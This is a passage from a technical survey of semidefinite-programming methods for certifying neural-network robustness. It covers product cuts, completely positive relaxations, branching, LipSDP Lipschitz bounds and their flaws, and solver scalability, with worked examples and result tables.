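Its derivation uses only $y_iz_i=0$, so it also holds in the relaxation, where dot products replace products. The right-hand side is at most 4/3, and the bound on $y_1+y_2$ falls to $4/\sqrt3\approx2.309$. The vectors $\vec y_{1,2}=\tfrac2{\sqrt3}\vec e\pm\tfrac23\vec v_2$ reach this bound when $\vec v_1$ is a unit vector whose component along $\vec e$ is 0.962. They violate another product constraint, $z_1(1+v_2)\ge0$, so adding it excludes them too.

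### Product cuts in practice

The number of products grows quickly, so a verifier has to choose among them. In 2022, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, added products to the layerwise program with triangle cuts. For a neuron with post-activation $p$ in $[l_p,u_p]$ and a neuron in the next layer with post-activation $q$ in $[l_q,u_q]$, they use

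$$(q-l_q)(p-l_p)\ge0,\qquad (q-l_q)(u_p-p)\ge0,\qquad (u_q-q)(p-l_p)\ge0.$$

Two consecutive layers of 100 neurons have 30,000 of these inequalities. Products within the second layer would add 19,800 more, but the experiments leave those out. The algorithm first solves the program with 10% of the cuts between layers. If the resulting bound does not certify the image, the algorithm tries again with 20%. It first adds the cuts for pairs of neurons joined by the largest weights, because these should restrict the next layer's neuron most.

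On random networks with 15 neurons per layer and four to ten hidden layers, the cuts helped more in the deeper networks. The first 20% of the cuts brought most of the improvement, while adding more kept increasing the running time.

The main experiments used 100 MNIST images. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the share certified with interval bounds and with symbolic bounds. Lan and colleagues estimated the times from five images with interval bounds.

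| Hidden layers | $\epsilon$ | Survived attack | Layerwise, triangle cuts | With product cuts | Seconds per image, without and with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 50 | 0.1 | 94% | 80%, 91% | 88%, 94% | 2,164 and 3,622 |
| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 91% | 60%, 75% | 82%, 90% | 1,900 and 3,297 |
| 8 × 100 | 0.015 | 86% | 22%, 35% | 56%, 70% | 7,119 and 10,800 |

With symbolic bounds, the product cuts certified every image that survived the attack on the first network and fell one percentage point short of that on the second. Running times rose by 50 to 75%. On the two one-layer networks from 2018, the layerwise program with symbolic bounds had already certified every image that survived the attack, so the cuts could not certify any more.

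The paper also reports an improvement from 0% to 82% on a network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons at $\epsilon=0.1$. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 0% is for the triangle linear program, while interval arithmetic certified 80% in the same table. The 0% and 80% are very unlikely to come from the same test, since a triangle program built on interval bounds certifies every image that interval arithmetic certifies. The network's training had also made its interval bounds unusually tight. The gain over interval arithmetic is two percentage points, and the method takes about 98 minutes of solver time per image.

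### Blocks of neurons and tighter bounds

The three ReLU constraints already describe one neuron exactly, so Khalife and colleagues try to tighten the relaxation through the links between neurons and the bounds on each neuron's values.

To link neurons, the method couples the unstable ones in blocks. A block can contain neurons from different layers, or neurons from one layer whose weight vectors point in similar directions. Instead of a copositive matrix, each block uses the sum described earlier, of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. The semidefinite part cannot improve a certificate, because the S-procedure already allows any remainder of that kind. The other part requires all products of the quantities $y_i$ and $z_i$ within a block to be nonnegative. For 300 neurons, 30 blocks of ten give 5,700 pairs of these quantities, compared with 179,700 for a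 single block.

To tighten the bounds, Khalife and colleagues enclose each layer's post-activations in a polytope, a region with flat faces, and solve one semidefinite program per face. The faces include an upper and a lower bound for every neuron, and others perpendicular to the directions that the next weight matrix stretches most. Linear programs over the polytope then give pre-activation bounds for the next layer. A polytope can exclude combinations of values that interval arithmetic allows, even when each value is possible on its own.

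They tested both ideas in 2026 on the aircraft collision avoidance networks, using the input set of a standard benchmark property. The table shows the average width of each method's interval for the first output. The ratios for the other four outputs are nearly the same. NNV and α-CROWN are established verifiers that do not use semidefinite programs.

| Method | Width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three ReLU constraints, interval bounds | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
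| The same with blocks of up to ten | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same with blocks and polytope bounds | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the polytopes |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |

The blocks narrowed the interval by 30%, and the polytope bounds narrowed it by another 27%. Nobody computed the true widths, so the remaining gap is unknown.

Five outputs need ten bounds, which take about 40 minutes of solver time per network with blocks and 83 seconds without them. Computing the polytopes adds 0.03 seconds per face in the first layer and 14.2 seconds per face in the sixth. The polytopes narrowed the neurons' intervals, relative to interval arithmetic, by 39% in the fifth layer and 62% in the sixth. Adding faces that link pairs of neurons raised the reduction in the deepest layer to between 96% and 98%, but took more computation.

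Other verifiers can use the polytope bounds too. When Khalife and colleagues passed them to α-CROWN, its output intervals became about 33% narrower. A verifier that splits the input set needs to compute the bounds only once, because they remain valid on every part.

They used this framework to verify three benchmark properties on every applicable network. For two of the properties, they split the input set whenever a single certificate was not enough.

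### The completely positive formulation

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) considers how much products of linear inequalities can tighten the relaxation, starting from a convex program that has no relaxation gap.

They write everything in nonnegative variables. Each neuron contributes $y$ and $z=y-x$, each input is the difference of two nonnegative numbers, and each inequality on the inputs becomes an equation with a nonnegative slack variable. Let $p$ be the vector of all these variables and $P$ the matrix that stands for $pp^\top$. The program requires the lifted matrix to be completely positive, meaning that

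$$\begin{bmatrix}P&p\\p^\top&1\end{bmatrix}=\sum_k\begin{bmatrix}p_k\\c_k\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}p_k\\c_k\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\qquad\text{with all entries of } p_k \text{ and } c_k \text{ nonnegative}.$$

Every positive semidefinite matrix has a decomposition like this if negative entries are allowed. The completely positive matrices form a smaller convex cone.

The network's linear equations enter the program twice. For an equation $a^\top p=b$, the program imposes both $a^\top p=b$ and $a^\top Pa=b^2$. Together they force every term of the decomposition to satisfy the equation, because $\sum_kc_k^2=1$ and therefore

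$$\sum_k\,(a^\top p_k-b\,c_k)^2\ =\ a^\top Pa-2b\,a^\top p+b^2\ =\ b^2-2b^2+b^2\ =\ 0.$$

The ReLU condition requires the matrix entry for $yz$ to be zero. This entry is the sum of each term's product of $y$ and $z$. These products are nonnegative, so each must be zero. Each term, after division by $c_k$, is therefore a real pass through the network. (A term with $c_k=0$ contributes nothing if the input set is bounded.) The lifted matrix is an average of these passes, and the value of a linear objective at an average is no better than its value at the best pass, so the optimal value is exact for any number of layers.

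The argument fails when entries can be negative, because the products of $y$ and $z$ from different terms can then cancel, as they do for the two false points on $[-1,3]$.

The exact program is convex, but verification is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring the matrix to be completely positive, because the other constraints are linear.

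Brown and colleagues relax complete positivity to double nonnegativity: the matrix must be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, which a semidefinite program can enforce. The two conditions are equivalent for matrices with up to four rows, but with five or more rows, some doubly nonnegative matrices are not completely positive.

Requiring the entries to be nonnegative amounts to imposing products of linear inequalities. Since the slack variables are among the entries, the relaxation includes the products of all the inequalities it contains, and Brown and colleagues prove that multiplying these inequalities again does not tighten it. For a neuron that acts directly on a bounded input, the relaxation includes both products that implied the triangle's upper edge, so it is exact on $[-1,3]$. The earlier methods omit some of these constraints. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues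 has none of the products between neurons, and DeepSDP has $y_iz_j\ge0$ but not $y_iy_j\ge0$ or $z_iz_j\ge0$.

The experiments used 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the earlier semidefinite methods. Relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000 without the constraint that matrix entries be nonnegative, and from 63 to 40,000 without the squared network equations. The earlier methods also omit some of these constraints but had far smaller errors, so their accuracy must come largely from the bounds on individual neurons.

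The networks were tiny, and the matrix grows quickly with network size. Counting the variables gives 31 rows for these networks. An MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons would need 4,139 rows and about 8.6 million sign conditions, although a factorised solver can reduce the work.

### A gap that products do not close

Double nonnegativity is not always enough, even with one hidden layer. The six-neuron network on the unit disc has a true maximum of 2 and a semidefinite bound of $3/\sqrt2\approx2.121$. For a neuron with unit weight vector $p$, the vectors that reach this bound are

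$$\vec y_p=\frac{\vec e+\vec p}{2\sqrt2},\qquad \vec z_p=\frac{\vec e-\vec p}{2\sqrt2}.$$

By the earlier calculation, no product of two such vectors is negative, so requiring products of the ReLU inequalities to be nonnegative leaves the bound at 2.121. The block coupling of Khalife and colleagues cannot lower the bound either, with any block size.

Products with the bounds do not tighten the relaxation here. The vector for $1-p\cdot v$ is $\vec e-\vec p/\sqrt2$, and its dot products with the vectors above and with others of the same form are all positive. The vector for the slack in the triangle's upper edge is about $0.146\,\vec e$, so its dot product with the vector for any inequality that already holds is nonnegative.

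Brown and colleagues require an input set with flat sides, so the disc falls outside their formulation. The example still works with a regular 12-sided polygon around the disc, with sides touching the circle at multiples of 30° from $w_1$. The polygon's corners are $1/\cos15°$ from the centre and the output grows in proportion to the input's length, so the true maximum is at most $2/\cos15°\approx2.071$. The vectors above still satisfy every condition of the doubly nonnegative relaxation, so its bound is at least 2.121. The completely positive program is exact, so the gap must come from the difference between the two cones.

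A sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs approximates the completely positive cone more and more closely and would eventually reduce this gap, but Brown and colleagues caution that the later ones scale poorly.

### Nonconvex cuts

Ma and Sojoudi address the missing rank condition more directly. Let $t$ be any weighted sum of the network's variables, and let $s$ be the value that the lifted matrix assigns to $t^2$. The rank condition would force $s=t^2$, but the semidefinite condition only gives $s\ge t^2$. It leaves out $s\le t^2$, which is not convex.

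If $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the straight line through the parabola's end points gives a valid upper limit,

$$s\ \le\ (l+u)\,t-lu.$$

When $t$ is a single pre-activation, this is the interval condition. The line lies far above the parabola if the interval is wide, so Ma and Sojoudi divide the interval into equal pieces, each with its own line. Because it is unknown which piece contains the true $t$, they use a linear program to search for a single linear inequality that holds in every piece and fails at the current relaxed solution. They add this inequality to the semidefinite program, solve it again and repeat.

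Splitting the range $[-1,3]$ once, at $x=1$, is enough to recover the upper edge of the triangle, $y-0.75x\le0.75$. On $[-1,1]$, the relaxation allows outputs up to $(x+1)/2$, so the objective $y-0.75x$ is at most $\tfrac12-\tfrac x4$, which reaches its maximum of 0.75 at $x=-1$. On $[1,3]$, the maximum of the objective is also 0.75, at $x=3$.

For a whole network, the algorithm chooses the weighted sums for which $s$ exceeds $t^2$ by the most. The weights come from the leading eigenvectors of the relaxed products minus the products of the relaxed values. This difference has the opposite sign in the paper, which would leave no positive eigenvalues. The bounds converge to the true value as the numbers of pieces and rounds increase.

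The added cuts in the 2020 iris results used this method. With 15 layers the trace gap fell from 492 to 61 with five pieces, and from 514 to 70 with 20. With ten layers it fell only from 31 to 27, but the certified share still rose to 80%, so a certificate does not require a solution close to rank one.

These gains took a lot of computation for such small networks. Each weighted sum needs two additional semidefinite programs to find its range, and the linear program that generates the cut is large. At ten layers, one data point took between 143 and 166 seconds, and more than half of that time went to generating cuts. The worst-case time is exponential.

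### Fixed directions and branching

The directions can also be chosen in advance. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio observed that the matrix of each ReLU equation, $y^2-xy=0$, has at most one negative eigenvalue. If $s=t^2$ holds along the corresponding eigenvector for every neuron, the relaxed solution is exact, so they add one line constraint per neuron. If the bound is still too weak, they halve the interval of the neuron with the largest violation and solve both cases.

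For the neuron with pre-activation in $[-1,3]$, the eigenvector gives $t=x+0.414y$, which ranges from −1 to 4.243. The line constraint has no effect until this range is split. At the false optimum, $s=6.5$, which is below the line's upper bound of 7.54. Halving the range lowers the bound to 2.25 on the half containing this point, which excludes the point.

The table shows the share of 100 images that each method certified in the 2023 experiments. The first three networks classify MNIST digits, and the last classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. β-CROWN is a branch-and-bound verifier based on linear bounds.

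| Hidden layers | $\epsilon$ | Survived attack | Single matrix | Layerwise, triangle cuts | With branching | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 91% | 52% | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 86% | 22% | 35% | 47% | 69% |
| 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 96% | 76% | 92% | 93% | 84% |
| 2 × 20 | 2/255 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 18% | 17% |

Branching improved the layerwise method by 1 to 12 percentage points and increased its solver time by 22% to 45%. On the first network, it took 1,379 seconds per image, while β-CROWN took 238 seconds using a graphics processor.

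The comparison omits the product cuts from 2022, which certified 90% on the first network and 70% on the second. Both figures are higher than the results with branching, although the product cuts took longer and ran on a different machine. The two papers give different radii for the second network, 0.015 and 0.026, but report the same attack and layerwise results, so one of the radii is probably a misprint. Another follow-up by Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio adds a nonlinear constraint and handles it by solving a sequence of convex layerwise programs. No published experiment combines product cuts with branching, though nothing in either method prevents it.

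## How do quadratic constraints bound a network's sensitivity?

The bounds so far each cover one input set, so a verifier has to solve new semidefinite programs for every image. A Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once. It is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(v)-f(v')\|\ \le\ L\,\|v-v'\|\qquad\text{for all inputs } v \text{ and } v',$$

with Euclidean lengths on both sides. No change to the input can move the output by more than $L$ times its own length.

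### From a constant to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier assigns $\hat v$ to class $c$, and the score of $c$ leads the next highest by $m$. If the output vector moves by a distance $r$, the difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,r$. An input change of length $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $L\epsilon$, so the label stays the same for

$$\epsilon\ <\ \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

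*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses this radius as a certificate. An upper bound on $L$ gives a smaller radius that is still safe. Once the bound is known, certifying each new image takes only one pass through the network. The certificate is weaker for perturbations limited per pixel, because changing each of 784 pixels by $\epsilon$ moves the image a Euclidean distance of $28\epsilon$.

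The simplest upper bound on a network's sensitivity is the product of its weight matrices' norms, or largest stretching factors. It is valid because a ReLU never increases the distance between two points. But it is usually loose, because the layers rarely all stretch the same signal as much as they can.

### The semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

Fazlyab and Robey's method, LipSDP, compares two passes through the network. Write $\Delta v$, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ for the differences between the two inputs, their pre-activations and their post-activations. The biases cancel, so $\Delta x=W^1\Delta v$ and the output changes by $W^2\Delta y$. Because the ReLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1, each $\Delta y_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta x_i$, and therefore

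$$\Delta y_i\,(\Delta x_i-\Delta y_i)\ \ge\ 0.$$

An inequality of this kind, quadratic in the differences, is an incremental quadratic constraint. The S-procedure then looks for multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$ and the smallest $\rho$ such that

$$\rho\,\|\Delta v\|^2-\|W^2\Delta y\|^2-2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta y_i(\Delta x_i-\Delta y_i)\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for all }\Delta v,\Delta y.$$

For two real passes the sum is nonnegative, so $\|W^2\Delta y\|^2\le\rho\|\Delta v\|^2$ and $L\le\sqrt\rho$. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, the condition becomes

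$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho I&W^{1\top}T\\TW^1&W^{2\top}W^2-2T\end{bmatrix}\ \preceq\ 0.$$

Deeper networks use the same stacking of layers as DeepSDP.

The maximum network is small enough to solve by hand. In the following identity, all variables stand for differences:

$$\begin{aligned}4(v_1^2+v_2^2)-(y_1+y_2-y_3)^2\ =\ &4y_1(v_1-v_2-y_1)+4y_2(v_2-y_2)+4y_3(-v_2-y_3)\\&+(2v_1-y_1)^2+(2v_2+y_1-y_2+y_3)^2+y_1^2+2(y_2+y_3)^2.\end{aligned}$$

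The first line on the right contains the three slope constraints and the second line is a sum of squares, so $L\le2$. The true constant is 1, because the maximum of two numbers changes by at most the larger of their two changes. The product of the norms is $\sqrt{2+\sqrt2}\cdot\sqrt3\approx3.20$.

The table shows the radius around the input (½, ½) within which each value certifies that the output stays below 1.5. The output at (½, ½) is ½. The factor $\sqrt2$ drops out of the radius because there is only one output.

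| Constant | Value | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 3.20 | 0.31 |
| LipSDP | 2 | 0.5 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 |

A ball centered at (½, ½) needs a radius of 0.71 to cover the unit box. LipSDP therefore cannot certify this threshold on the box, but the semidefinite relaxation for single inputs can.

### The error in the coupled version

The 2019 paper also allows multipliers that couple pairs of neurons. They apply the coupling constraint from DeepSDP to differences:

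$$(\Delta y_i-\Delta y_j)\bigl(\Delta y_i-\Delta y_j-(\Delta x_i-\Delta x_j)\bigr)\ \le\ 0.$$

This constraint holds for single inputs, but for differences it can fail, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. In their example, one ReLU's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first output does not change and the second rises by 1. The left-hand side is then (−1)(−1 − 0.5) = 1.5. (Their version of the expression should come to −3, not the printed −2, but either value violates the constraint.)

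The mistake is in the proof of Lemma 1, which assumes that the same function maps a change $\delta$ in pre-activation to the change in output for every neuron. For neuron $i$, that function is $\varphi(x_i+\delta)-\varphi(x_i)$, which depends on the starting point $x_i$, and $x_i$ differs from neuron to neuron.

The resulting bound can be badly wrong. Pauli and colleagues give the network

$$f(v)=\tanh(v+1)-\tanh(v-1)-\tfrac12,$$

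which stays within 0.0843 of the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ and has a steepest slope close to 1. Both neurons have the same input weight, so $\Delta x_1=\Delta x_2$, and the false constraint forces $\Delta y_1=\Delta y_2$. The output change would then always be zero, and the program accepts any positive $L$, however small.

Two of the three published variants, LipSDP-Neuron (one multiplier per neuron) and LipSDP-Layer (one per layer), remain valid because their $T$ is diagonal. In the maximum network all three multipliers are equal, so both variants give 2. LipSDP-Network, the variant with coupling and supposedly the most accurate, is unsound. The error doesn't affect DeepSDP, which applies the coupling to single inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still cites the original lemma for the bound, so anyone implementing the bound from that review should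 check that $T$ is diagonal.

Pauli and colleagues used the diagonal version during training. For a fixed $T$, they can rewrite the condition to be linear in the weights, and their algorithm can keep the bound below a chosen value throughout training.

### What a difference hides

No equation like $y(y-x)=0$ holds for differences. For any $\Delta x>0$ and any $\Delta y$ between 0 and $\Delta x$, raising the pre-activation from $\Delta y-\Delta x$ to $\Delta y$ raises the output from 0 to $\Delta y$. The ReLU's differences therefore fill the whole double wedge, so every incremental constraint that holds for the ReLU also holds for any other activation with slopes between 0 and 1.

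The bound also doesn't depend on the biases, so it has to hold for every network with the same weights. If the three neurons of the maximum network had biases −10, 10 and 10, the output near the origin would be $(v_2+10)-(-v_2+10)=2v_2$. The Lipschitz constant with those biases is 2, so no incremental constraint can lower LipSDP's bound for this network.

The bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by any factor. The network $\max(0,v)-\max(0,v)$ always outputs zero, but LipSDP gives 1, because its bound must also hold for networks with the same weights but different biases, where the two terms no longer cancel.

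In the 2019 experiments on MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods and came close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. Fazlyab and Robey's team took that norm as a lower bound on $L$ and concluded that their bounds were nearly exact. For a ReLU network, however, the norm is a lower bound only if some input activates all the neurons at once. In the maximum network, no input activates both the second and the third neuron, and the norm of the product is $\sqrt2$, which is more than the true constant. LipSDP's bound can never be below this norm, because the identity function satisfies all its constraints. The experiments therefore show that LipSDP was close to the best possible bound based on slopes, but the true constants could be lower.

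### The complete set for differences

Some valid incremental constraints cannot be expressed with LipSDP's diagonal multipliers. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found examples in which these other constraints gave better bounds, though they had initially conjectured that there were no others. To describe the complete set, they treat two inputs to $n$ ReLUs as one input to $2n$ ReLUs and apply their theorem for single inputs. This gives $4^n$ copositivity conditions, which is 64 for three neurons and more than a million for ten.

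One of the new constraints couples two neurons correctly:

$$(\Delta x_i-\Delta x_j)^2+2\,\Delta y_i\,\Delta y_j\ \ge\ 0.$$

If $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta x_j$ have the same sign, the output changes do too, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, $\Delta y_i\Delta y_j$ is at least $\Delta x_i\Delta x_j$, so the left-hand side is at least $\Delta x_i^2+\Delta x_j^2$. The proof uses only the slope bounds, so this constraint is no more specific to the ReLU than the others.

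One test network has three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. The product of the norms is about 2.53, and LipSDP gives 1.2528. Adding the new coupling constraints does not change LipSDP's value, but the complete set lowers it to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs is also 1.1817, which is the network's slope when all three neurons are active. The bound from the complete set is therefore exact here, but it is only 6% lower than LipSDP's and takes 3.6 seconds to compute instead of 0.3.

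### Fixing one of the two inputs

A verifier can recover the lost information by fixing one of the inputs. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai et al., 2023) bounds $\|f(v)-f(\hat v)\|$ for all $v$ in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a given $\hat v$, for networks with one hidden layer. The paper calls the largest such change the local Lipschitz constant, although it is a distance and not a ratio. Since $f(\hat v)$ is a known vector, only $v$ varies, and all the single-input constraints apply, including $y_iz_i=0$ and the products of nonnegative quantities. The biases again affect the bound, and the verifier can remove neurons that are stable on the ball.

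For the maximum network, take the ball of radius ½ around (½, ½). The second and third neurons are stable there, so the output is $y+v_2$ with $y=\max(0,v_1-v_2)$. Let $\vec u_1$ and $\vec u_2$ be the vectors that stand for the two input changes. In the vector picture the output change has length at most

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\|\vec u_1+\vec u_2\|+\|\vec u_1-\vec u_2\|\bigr)\ \le\ \tfrac12,$$

by the parallelogram law. An output change of at most ½ over a distance of ½ corresponds to a ratio of 1, the true constant.

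Ebihara and colleagues also test whether the bound is exact by solving the dual program and checking whether the lifted matrix has rank one. If it does, the bound is exact and the matrix contains a worst-case input. The test also works with DeepSDP's multipliers, because they include the three constraints that define the ReLU, so a rank-one solution still comes from a real input. Ebihara and colleagues remark that the test is not available with these multipliers, which would be correct if the multipliers were based on slopes alone.

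The test cannot show that a bound is loose. In the example above, the inputs (1, ½) and (½, 1) both change the output by ½, and the average of their lifted matrices is an optimal solution of rank two. A standard solver would return a matrix of rank at least two, so the test would be inconclusive even though the bound is exact.

Ebihara and colleagues applied the method to one image and an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons. For $\epsilon=0.1$, removing the stable neurons left 26. The solver took 2,289 seconds and returned a rank-one solution, so the largest output change is exactly 0.1416. The leading score exceeded the next by 0.2101, so changing the label would require an output change of at least $0.2101/\sqrt2\approx0.1486$. No perturbation in the ball can therefore change the label. The ball is small, with a radius of 0.1 compared with the image's Euclidean norm of 9.97.

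### Estimates for larger networks

Exact Lipschitz constants are hard to compute in general. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) gives a reduction from MAX-2SAT, a standard hard problem, to ReLU networks with a single input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) gives a mixed-integer formulation that is exact for almost all ReLU networks. The exceptions include networks where two neurons switch at the same inputs, as the second and third neurons of the maximum network do.

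LipSDP handles moderately large networks. For one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 473. For 500 layers of 100 neurons, they took 708 and 216 seconds, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds. Splitting loosens the bound because the direction one block stretches most may not be the one the next block stretches most. If every weight matrix is its own block, the result is the product of the matrices' norms, which in the three-neuron example is twice the LipSDP bound.

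Later methods try to avoid this loss. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces LipSDP's large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, so the bound stays the same. *ECLipsE* (2024) uses a matrix decomposition to work through the network in stages, and reports bounds comparable to those of earlier methods with much shorter running times. It handles convolutional layers only by unrolling them into large fully connected ones, and it leaves residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, to future work. Vahedi Noori and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wang, Hu and others that scales these semidefinite programs to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Because all these methods build on slope constraints, their bounds can at best reach the Lipschitz constant for the worst choice of biases.

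## Can the semidefinite programs be solved for large networks?

In experiments so far, semidefinite verifiers usually took minutes per image on networks with a few hundred neurons. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and graphics processors. Researchers have tried to get past this limit with simpler programs and solvers that need less computation. Some of these methods return a number that is not a proven bound until a further check succeeds.

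### The cost of an interior-point step

Interior-point methods approach the optimum through the inside of the set of allowed matrices. At each step they factorise matrices as large as the lifted matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, with 1,285 rows, took about 25 minutes per image. At cubic growth, solving the relaxation for the largest network in the SDP-CROWN experiments, which has about 65,000 neurons, would take about six years per image, and storing its lifted matrix once would take 34 gigabytes. The time estimate is only a rough guide, because running times also depend on the solver and the formulation. For example, Zhang needed 5 to 20 minutes with the commercial solver MOSEK for a matrix of at most 200 rows.

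Each step also requires solving a linear system with one equation per multiplier, which can take more computation than the factorisation when the relaxation has many constraints. The doubly nonnegative relaxation of a 500-neuron MNIST network has about 8.6 million sign conditions, so storing the linear system in full would take about 590 terabytes.

The amount of computation required also affects the quality of the bounds. Tight pre-activation bounds would require solving two more semidefinite programs for every hidden neuron, so verifiers usually compute these bounds with faster but looser methods.

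### Interior-point vanishing

An interior-point method for semidefinite programs needs a strictly feasible matrix to exist, meaning one that meets all the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda and colleagues found that such matrices become scarce as networks get deeper, and they call this interior-point vanishing.

A single neuron can leave the relaxation with little or no interior. If bounds show that a post-activation $y$ lies between 0 and $u$, the relaxation includes $G_{yy}\le u\,y$, which implies $G_{yy}\le u^2$. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix is never larger than its smallest diagonal entry. A neuron with $u=0.001$ therefore limits the smallest eigenvalue to at most one millionth, and a neuron with $u=0$ leaves no interior. A verifier can remove neurons that are proven inactive, but bounds that are quick to compute do not identify all of them.

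To measure the effect, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue, using 512-bit arithmetic. For MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, this value averaged $2\times10^{-5}$ with two layers and $4\times10^{-9}$ with eight. With ten layers, the solver finished only 18% of the problems, and the average was $-4\times10^{-10}$, which must be numerical error because it is negative. The earlier trend would give about $10^{-10}$ at ten layers, which is smaller than this error, so the experiment cannot show whether the interior is missing or only too thin for the solver to find.

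Without an interior, the usual guarantee that the lifted problem and its dual have equal optimal values no longer applies. Ueda and colleagues point out that a solver may then fail to identify an optimal solution, because it stops only when the gap between the two values is nearly zero.

For box and ball inputs, however, the two values remain equal at any depth. If the input constraint has a positive multiplier and the multipliers on the ReLU equations shrink quickly enough from layer to layer, the squared terms in the S-procedure's remainder outweigh the cross terms. A large enough threshold $d$ then makes all the eigenvalues of the remainder matrix positive. The dual problem therefore always has an interior, so the two values are equal by a standard duality theorem. Optimal multipliers may still not exist, because the multipliers may grow without limit as the solver approaches the best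 bound. This can cause numerical difficulty, but it does not make the relaxation looser.

Ueda and colleagues tested five remedies:

- **ε-SDP** allows each ReLU equation an error of up to 0.01.
- **LeakySDP** enlarges the set of allowed outputs to include those of a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.
- **B-Remove** drops the bounds on hidden neurons.
- **D-Scale** rescales the matrix by the neurons' upper bounds.
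- **W-Scale** rescales the weights so that no neuron has very small ones.

The table shows the share of MNIST problems that an ordinary-precision solver completed, with 50 problems at each depth. It compares the remedies with the original relaxation and with the layerwise program of Batten and colleagues.

| Hidden layers | Original | Layerwise | ε-SDP | B-Remove | LeakySDP | D-Scale | W-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
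| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two existing programs left 41% of all problems unsolved, and B-Remove solved 88% of those. (The printed formula for W-Scale divides each bias only by its own layer's factor. To leave the network's output unchanged, each bias must also be divided by the factors of all earlier layers.)

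All five remedies keep the bound sound, because they either enlarge the set of allowed matrices or rescale the problem. ε-SDP loosened the bounds noticeably, while B-Remove had little effect. But Ueda and colleagues could compare bounds only on problems that every method solved, which excluded nearly all networks with ten or more layers. Their comparison therefore does not contradict Chiu and Zhang's finding that hidden bounds matter most in deep networks.

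### What an unfinished run proves

An interior-point solver optimizes the lifted matrix and the multipliers together, but only the multipliers give a guaranteed bound. If the goal is an upper bound on an output, a suboptimal lifted matrix gives a value below the relaxation's maximum, which may even be below the network's true maximum.

Multipliers can prove a bound before they are optimal. Let $R$ be the remainder matrix in the S-procedure for a threshold $d$. If its smallest eigenvalue is $-\delta$ instead of zero or more, then $w^\top Rw\ge-\delta\|w\|^2$, so the objective never exceeds

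$$d+\delta\,\max\|w\|^2,$$

where the maximum is over real passes through the network. Pre-activation bounds limit this maximum.

For the earlier neuron on $[-1,3]$ with objective $y-0.75x$, the best multipliers, $\gamma=\tfrac18$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, prove a bound of 0.875. If the solver stops at $\lambda=0.6$ instead, with $\gamma$ unchanged, the smallest eigenvalue of $R$ for $d=0.875$ is about −0.0206. Since $\|w\|^2=1+x^2+y^2$ is at most 19, the objective is at most $0.875+19\cdot0.0206\approx1.27$. The same calculation for $\lambda=0.51$ gives a bound of 0.91.

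The correction is useful even when a solver reports success. Ueda and colleagues note that MOSEK's tolerances can permit slightly negative eigenvalues, and in one case they saw its solution violate equations by around $10^{-5}$.

First-order dual methods lower the corrected bound by changing the multipliers in small steps, using only gradients. They need the smallest eigenvalue of $R$ and its eigenvector, which they can estimate by multiplying $R$ by trial vectors. Since $R$ consists of the network's weight matrices, each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, and the solver never has to store a full matrix. Dathathri and colleagues published a solver of this type in 2020, and according to Ueda and colleagues it outperformed interior-point methods.

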